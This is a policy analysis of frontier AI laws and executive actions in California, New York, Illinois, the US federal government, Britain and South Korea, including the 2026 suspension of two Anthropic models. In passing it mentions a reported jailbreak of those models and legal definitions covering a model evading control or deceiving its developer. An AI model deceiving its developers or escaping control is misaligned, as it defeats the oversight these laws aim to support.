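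In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not people used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to act, and said that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing.

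Newsom's point about use is the usual argument for regulating AI at deployment, but it suits lending or hiring better than the dangers SB 1047 addressed, such as theft of a model's weights, which can happen however customers use the model. Newsom also seems to have accepted a size threshold in a milder law. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and applies regardless of how people use the model. The bills differ mainly in how much they require of developers.

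### How three states reached similar laws

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and others check what they disclose. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, and an analysis by the California Assembly described it as "much narrower than its predecessor". In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that companies hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS.

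New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one close to California's law.

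The changes considerably weakened the act. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, and developers no longer had to publish a safety plan before releasing a model. The amended text also drops the December version's clause on models distilled from larger ones. Descriptions of the act from before March 2026 may be out of date.

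Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Illinois was the first state to require yearly outside audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Before signing the law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

### Which companies the laws cover

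The laws in all three states apply once a developer starts a large training run. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The other two states use almost the same definition. None of the laws puts duties on deployers or cloud companies.

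The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a safety framework, but they must publish basic facts about a model at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the acts' civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

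These are the main provisions for large developers in the final texts of the three laws:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | More than 10²⁶ operations |
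| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report at release | By the time of launch | By the time of launch | By the time of launch, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
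| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration | Not required | Every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

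### What large developers have to do

The companies' main duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. It therefore covers work that begins long before release. The laws cover "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

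The states let each company decide which capabilities are too dangerous and how strong its security must be. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York requires it to describe in detail how it "handles" each one, which leaves less room for vague answers but still sets no minimum. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described California's version as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. That flexibility helps a law keep up with research, but a company that promises less than its rivals also has less to comply with.

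A company must nevertheless follow the framework it publishes. If it promises to test each model for biological-weapons knowledge before giving it to all its staff, for example, it breaks the law by skipping the test. Companies have published such plans voluntarily for years, but they could previously ignore them with little legal risk.

When a large developer releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can publish this at launch, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as release. In Illinois, the duty to report at release has no separate start date, so it appears to apply from January 2027, a year before the framework that the risk assessments are supposed to be based on.

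Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company that made no assessment in a given quarter must send anything.

The three states' incident reporting rules are narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, even if the thief is a foreign government. Loss of control must be reported only if it leads to death or injury, if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, or if the harm was itself catastrophic. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a report within five days. Incidents in July 2026 exposed defects in the reporting rules, and California has since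 moved to amend its own.

### Whether an official can stop a training run

None of the three acts gives an official the power to stop a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model. If a large developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can sue for a fine. All three acts omit SB 1047's general provision for injunctions, and SB 53 mentions injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The acts leave remedies under other laws intact, but an attorney general who wanted a court to halt training would need to find a legal basis in one of those laws.

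New York and Illinois each have a rule that resembles a licensing requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The statement need only list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, unless the regulator asks for more. The law gives no grounds for rejecting a company because its model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day and must pay its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois sets the same daily fine.

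A company's own framework could do more to stop a training run than the registration rule. If the company promises in its framework to pause training once a model passes a certain test, continuing would be a violation. But a company can change its framework without the state's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could relax a limit that a model was about to exceed and explain the decision afterward, though the ban on misleading statements would prohibit it from lying about the change.

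The fines are also small compared with the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, so a $1 million fine would add less than 2 per cent. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose 0.005 per cent of it to such a fine, while the EU's maximum is 3 per cent. A lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine, by damaging its reputation or its relations with customers and insurers.

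New York's rules could become stricter without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, sets up an office in the state's financial regulator and lets it write rules. The office may consider, for example, requiring companies to submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. These examples concern reporting and publication, so they offer little support for a rule letting the office halt development.

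### Who checks whether companies follow their plans

California relies mostly on disclosure and whistleblowers. Its Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or demand an unredacted framework. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the full text for five years, but the act does not require them to show it to the state. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full safety protocol on request.

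Whistleblowers can fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. METR notes that a general California law also protects other employees who report violations. METR also thinks a change to Illinois's general whistleblower law may protect even people who go to the press.

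From 2028, Illinois will also require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. It must let the auditor see unredacted documents, though it may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Once the auditor delivers its findings, the developer has 30 days to make a redacted version public, along with a summary. The state, too, is entitled only to a redacted copy.

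As METR points out, this audit checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework even if the tests were poor. The auditor would still discover if a company never ran the tests it promised, which outsiders in California now have little chance of finding out.

There is little public evidence of what SB 53 has achieved in its first year. The public can read the frameworks and release reports that companies post, but the incident reports and internal-use summaries they send to the state are exempt from public-records requests. California's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027, and it will give only anonymous, combined information. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Until these reports appear, a lack of known violations will be weak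 evidence that companies are complying.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) is the fullest study of SB 53 so far, and is mainly a guide to making the law work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it gives governments information they can use to write later rules. They argue that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also treat some basic choices as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so they know the system well but are not entirely detached from it.

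The case for SB 53 as a source of evidence depends heavily on those improvements. Without them, the state would learn about a theft of model weights only when someone is injured and could not readily compare a company's claims with its internal records, so it would collect much less evidence than the law's supporters hope. But legislators could build on the law's requirement that the state set up a channel for incident reports and on its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

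### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal law could override all three acts. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. In March 2026, after two earlier legislative attempts had failed, the White House asked Congress for a national standard to replace state rules (Hayden, *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*). That June, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, an idea it called "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared the same week. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) called it the best federal proposal yet on frontier AI safety,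 but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

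## United States: federal review before release

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so federal policy has come from executive orders and agencies' existing powers. President Biden's administration required developers to report on training. President Trump's administration has focused on the weeks around a model's release. It has mostly asked for early access, but in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two models.

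### Reports on training, 2023 to 2025

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president place demands on industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could, for example, help with weapons or cyberattacks or evade human control. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

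Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of adversarial testing, known as red-teaming. Until official testing guidance was ready, they had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself.

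Owners had to disclose the location and capacity of any computing cluster that was in a single data centre and could theoretically perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days, so officials could have compared a company's reports about its training with the hardware it had.

The order required companies to report, but it did not let officials refuse or halt a training run. Still, the government would have learned months before launch how well a company protected its model weights, which no later federal document requires. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

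### How Mythos changed federal policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in software. According to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the model exposed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. No federal rule required this restriction, and another developer with a similar model might have released it publicly.

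The government already had one way to examine models early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has voluntary testing agreements with five companies. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public or include every frontier developer. CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, and the current agreements cover both classified and unclassified work, according to AI CERTs.

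White House officials wanted a more formal arrangement but disagreed about how far to go. The president pulled a draft order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies in competition with Chinese ones. That draft would have asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

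*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) required agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" for early use.

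The 30 days come before release to those partners. Some summaries, such as the one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe them as the 30 days before public release, which could come considerably later. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days.

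The order also covers fewer dangers than Biden's did. Its tests measure only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model for review. The Congressional Research Service warns that even models with dangerous hacking abilities could escape scrutiny if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

### Two interventions before the framework existed

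Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public on 9 June. When the safeguards flagged a user's request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled it instead, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). Anthropic had tested these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes a Lawfare article. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls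 of this kind.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) gives a more serious account, in which Amazon reportedly gave the administration a report on a jailbreak that opened access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried about China getting access to the model. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

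On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company began restoring access the next day.

OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch that day. RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

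Both interventions took place before the voluntary framework was due, so they are good evidence of what the administration is willing to do but weaker evidence of how the framework works.

### A secret framework and a public promise

The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, but it has not published the text. A few days later, Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, called the framework "secretive" in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information.

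In August, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review. It sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices on 1 September to enforce the request, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

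According to Allen, the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release the code. If so, it leaves out open-weight models, for which a check before release matters most.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the end of September after a meeting with Trump. It deals with development more than the June order does. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended). They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into systems, to accept outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee review reports on these controls.

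The White House did not announce any way to enforce the commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The public can judge the promise about assessments only if companies or assessors publish enough of the results.

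### What the documents provide and what officials did

The four questions for reading a law give quite different answers for the two executive orders and for the interventions of June 2026:

| Question | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409, as written | What happened in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings it into play? | Developing or intending to develop a model above the threshold | An NSA finding on cyber capabilities, and the developer's choice to take part | Anthropic: apparently a reported jailbreak, after release. OpenAI: a government request, before release |
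| Whom does it bind? | Developers and owners of large clusters | No developer | Anthropic, by directive. OpenAI agreed to a request |
| What must companies do? | Report on training, weights and tests | Nothing; they may offer early access | Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals. OpenAI limited its launch to partners known to the government |
| Who can stop the work? | No one, under the reporting rules | No one | The Commerce Department stopped access to two models. The government delayed the public launch of a third |

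Much of the second column would be different for the Joint Commitment because it concerns a company's internal controls, but it is not legally binding either.

None of the 2026 measures required a company to report a training run or gave an official express power to halt one. The June directive did affect internal use. Export law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so Anthropic had to bar its foreign employees from the two models, while its American employees could keep using them. This restriction makes sense if the danger is that another country obtains the model, but it would do little about a model that misbehaves during testing.

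### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare, he asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

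Conner had made the case for the label in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the administration set the standards and decide who gets a model early and when the public gets it. He considers the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer, and doubts that OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was truly voluntary. When OpenAI was finally able to launch GPT-5.6, Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light".

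Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. A post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as, in practice, an involuntary preapproval regime. Its writer had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and saw the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The administration says the framework is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order bars interpreting its provisions on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. King & Spalding reports that the White House, in a social media post, also denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration presents the framework as balancing American leadership in AI with the security of critical infrastructure.

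A developer that refused to take part in the federal review would not violate the order. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that a compulsory system would need statutory authority, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block a system that lacked it. But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control law, a separate power that the order leaves intact. A company deciding whether to refuse an official request has to consider that power too.

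"De facto licensing" is therefore a reasonable description of the incentives, though the evidence that companies cannot refuse comes from only two cases. OpenAI might have agreed even without Anthropic's example, perhaps because the government is a valuable customer. A company that declined a review and launched without consequences would be good evidence for the administration's position, but outsiders would struggle to identify one because the list of participants is secret.

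### Missing criteria, deadlines and appeals

A licensing law normally sets out what applicants have to show, when they can expect an answer and how they can challenge a refusal. The federal government has published almost none of this for its reviews, and the cases of June 2026 show some of the practical problems that result.

Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government and had warned at launch that users would probably find some ways around them. It still could not know how resistant the safeguards had to be, because there was no public standard. The company argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Even if officials were right about the danger, other developers learned little about what to fix in their own models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported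 that some in the industry were by then longing for Biden-style regulation.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published questions would let developers train a model to pass, and might show foreign intelligence services what the NSA is looking for. The government could still publish which kinds of ability it tests for, what evidence it accepts and who makes the decision. It could also explain the result to the company's cleared staff and publish a short summary for everyone else.

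The lack of a deadline is hardest on customers. During the 18 days between the directive and the lifting of the controls, Anthropic could tell them only that it hoped to restore access soon. Altman could promise no more than that OpenAI was working towards general release as fast as it could. Lawyers at Fenwick point out that businesses that rely on these models without building them now face a new risk of delay, in Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. (Foreign customers face further risks, because export controls apply to them first.)

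A decision given without reasons is also difficult to appeal. Anthropic had a letter without specifics and some evidence given verbally by officials, so it had to guess which report it was answering. The June order does not help, because it includes the usual clause saying that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company could sue over an export directive, but the court might rule too late for the launch to be commercially worthwhile.

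Keeping the reasons secret also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026, after a dispute over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the directive was partly a way to hurt the company. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the evidence, and they would have the same doubt about an approval. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what its models are allowed to output.

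The best argument for broad discretion is speed, because officials cannot wait weeks for a hearing if attackers are using a hosted model to break into hospitals. But officials could order a short suspension at once, give the company written reasons within days and let a court review any extension. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, and Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and judicial review. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system for weights should include free speech protections from the start, even though it is unclear whether American courts would treat weights as speech.

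## Countries that import most of their frontier AI

Most governments have no authority over the laboratories that train the AI models their citizens use. The leading laboratories are in the United States and China, so an official in London or Delhi cannot inspect a training run or check how a company guards its weights. These governments can still regulate how people use AI at home, set conditions for offering a model in their market, test models by agreement with developers, or work with other countries on common rules. Britain has relied mainly on voluntary testing and on applying existing rules to the use of AI, while South Korea has passed a law that also applies to foreign companies with Korean users.

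### Developer states and deployer states

*Global AI Governance*, an article by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer on the University of Oxford's law blog, extends the distinction between developers and deployers from companies to countries. A developer state is home to companies that train leading general-purpose models, and there may be only two to four such states. Most other countries are deployer states, where companies mainly adapt foreign models or build them into products. A grey zone between the two includes countries with important intermediaries, or with businesses that alter other companies' models so much that they might count as developers themselves.

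The distinction matters mostly for enforcement. Any country can write rules for foreign companies that serve its people, as the EU did in its AI Act and its data-protection law. But Hacker and colleagues point out that when a foreign company breaks those rules, a small state usually cannot take action against the people responsible or seize the company's assets, whereas it can easily take action against a bank or hospital in its territory. They therefore advise deployer states to regulate local deployers and cooperate on standards that might influence developers abroad.

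A government could also require companies to keep part of the AI supply chain inside its borders. A draft EU security scheme for cloud services, for example, reserved its highest rating for providers with their data and global headquarters in the EU, though officials later weakened the requirement. Such a rule would let a government shut down the computers that run a model, but would not affect how the developer trained it. Keeping copies of the weights in more countries would give thieves more places to steal them from.

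Rules on local deployers do little about stolen model weights or an accident during testing in California, though either could affect people in the importing country. An importing country also cannot control what the exporting government does. In June 2026, the US directive on Anthropic's models cut off foreign users who had no say in the decision.

### How five countries answer the four questions

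None of these five countries requires official approval before a developer trains or releases a general-purpose model. Their rules differ more in whom they bind and what happens to a company that ignores them:

| | What brings the rules into play | Whom they bind | What companies must do | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mostly use in a regulated sector, or use of personal data | Mostly businesses that use AI or sell it for a regulated purpose | Follow existing law; testing of frontier models is voluntary | Sector regulators can act against particular uses |
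| South Korea | An effect on Korean users or the Korean market; training compute for the safety duties | Korean and foreign companies that develop AI or offer products built on it | Inform users, manage risks in high-impact uses and assess the largest models | The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| Japan | Developing, offering or using AI | Companies, research bodies and public authorities | Cooperate with government measures; detailed guidelines are voluntary | No one, under the AI Promotion Act |
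| India | Use of personal data; AI-generated media on online platforms | Organisations that handle the data, and the platforms | Protect data and label AI-generated media; general AI guidelines are voluntary | The government can block online services on grounds such as national security |
| Singapore | Use of personal data; deepfakes of election candidates | Organisations that handle the data, and people who publish the deepfakes | Protect data and obey the deepfake ban; AI governance frameworks are voluntary | The data regulator can halt unlawful use of personal data |

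### Britain: sector regulators and a testing institute

Britain has no general AI statute. Instead, the financial regulator oversees lenders that use AI to score applicants, the medicines regulator oversees companies that sell diagnostic software, and the Information Commissioner oversees almost anyone who uses personal data. Jonathan Reynolds, the business and trade secretary, defended this arrangement in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Regulators who already understand lending or medicine can enforce the rules against companies they know. But a foreign developer that sells a general-purpose model may not belong to any of these sectors.

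Ministers have suggested that copyright law fills part of this gap. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said Britain's copyright rules already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told her that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but the law does not prohibit training a frontier model, and a company could use material it owns or has licensed.

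Copyright law is even less useful against models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

For frontier models, the government relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests models by agreement with their developers. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. They evaluate what models can do and test their safeguards, sometimes before release. At the time, they were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. More recently, they found that two OpenAI tools could break AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

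These tests can give the government early warning and help developers fix faults, but AISI has no power to demand access to a model or to block the release of one that does badly. The government has to negotiate for access. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with laboratories and the US government to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release.

On the same day, in a speech called *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared the present with the early industrial revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors. Narayan argued that the state needs expertise as well as laws. The factory inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no comparable right.

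### The argument over mandatory testing

On 6 December 2026, Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His two main reasons were that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that no single country could pass such a law, because much of the race was between the United States and China (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He thought having rules but no one to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear, the Press Association reported (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

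Officials also fear that creating a regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This is a serious problem for a voluntary system, because developers can respond to tighter rules by withdrawing the cooperation that the government depends on. But this dependence also means that the present arrangement lasts only as long as the companies and the US government agree to it.

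Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds is right that Britain could not enforce a testing law inside a Californian laboratory, but it could make tests a condition of offering a model to British customers, much as the EU requires evaluations of the largest models on its market. The developer could then test the model, let AISI test it, or stay out of Britain. Britain could pass such a law on its own, though how many developers would stay out as a result is disputed.

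Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wants testing before release to become the norm, which could happen by international agreement instead of British law. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same BBC programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause, which Britain could not bring about alone. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Such powers could work on data centres and services in Britain, but a model running on computers abroad could still attack British networks.

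### The cyber bill's route to foreign developers

Despite Reynolds's objections to a testing law, the government has sought some powers over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The bill covers businesses that provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established, according to the law firm Travers Smith's briefing *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations, written after consultation with industry, would set the details.

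In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, Smith (2026) thinks the amendment could do much more. If an energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such broad powers.

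Smith opposes the clause, and the later regulations could be much narrower. Even on her reading, a developer would become a critical supplier only once an essential service depended on its model. By then the model would usually be on the market, so the clause would not create a general review before release, though a regulator might require tests of the next version. Enforcement would also be uneven, because officials could tell a British power company to stop using a model but would have less influence over a foreign developer, especially one that had published its weights and had no contract with the power company.

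Narayan's October statement points to a more modest use of the bill. The minister wanted better ways to identify and report near misses (incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not) and to share what organisations learn from them. The government would learn about failures in Britain from these reports, but it would still need AISI's agreements and whatever reports other governments choose to share to know what happens inside foreign laboratories.

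### South Korea: a general law with a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It both promotes and regulates the AI industry, and the Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for both. The Act applies to companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services built on it. Under Article 4, it also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so an American company is not exempt just because it runs its chatbot from the United States.

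The Act's strictest rules on development concern the largest models. Under Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system whose training compute reaches a level set by decree. The company must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of its work to the ministry. The decree sets the level at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California uses, but adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, so a model could pass the compute threshold without being covered.

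A second set of duties depends on how the AI is used. The Act treats AI as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, which include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, lending and the assessment of students. A company must check in advance whether its product qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the product qualifies, the company needs a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results as far as technically possible, protections for users, human supervision and records of its safety measures. Companies must also tell users when a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and label generated content.

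South Korea's Act requires some foreign AI companies to have a local representative, partly because of the enforcement problem that Hacker and colleagues describe. A company without an office in the country must appoint a representative if it has total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), annual revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The representative submits safety results and deals with the ministry. This gives officials a contact in Seoul but not access to the company's laboratory.

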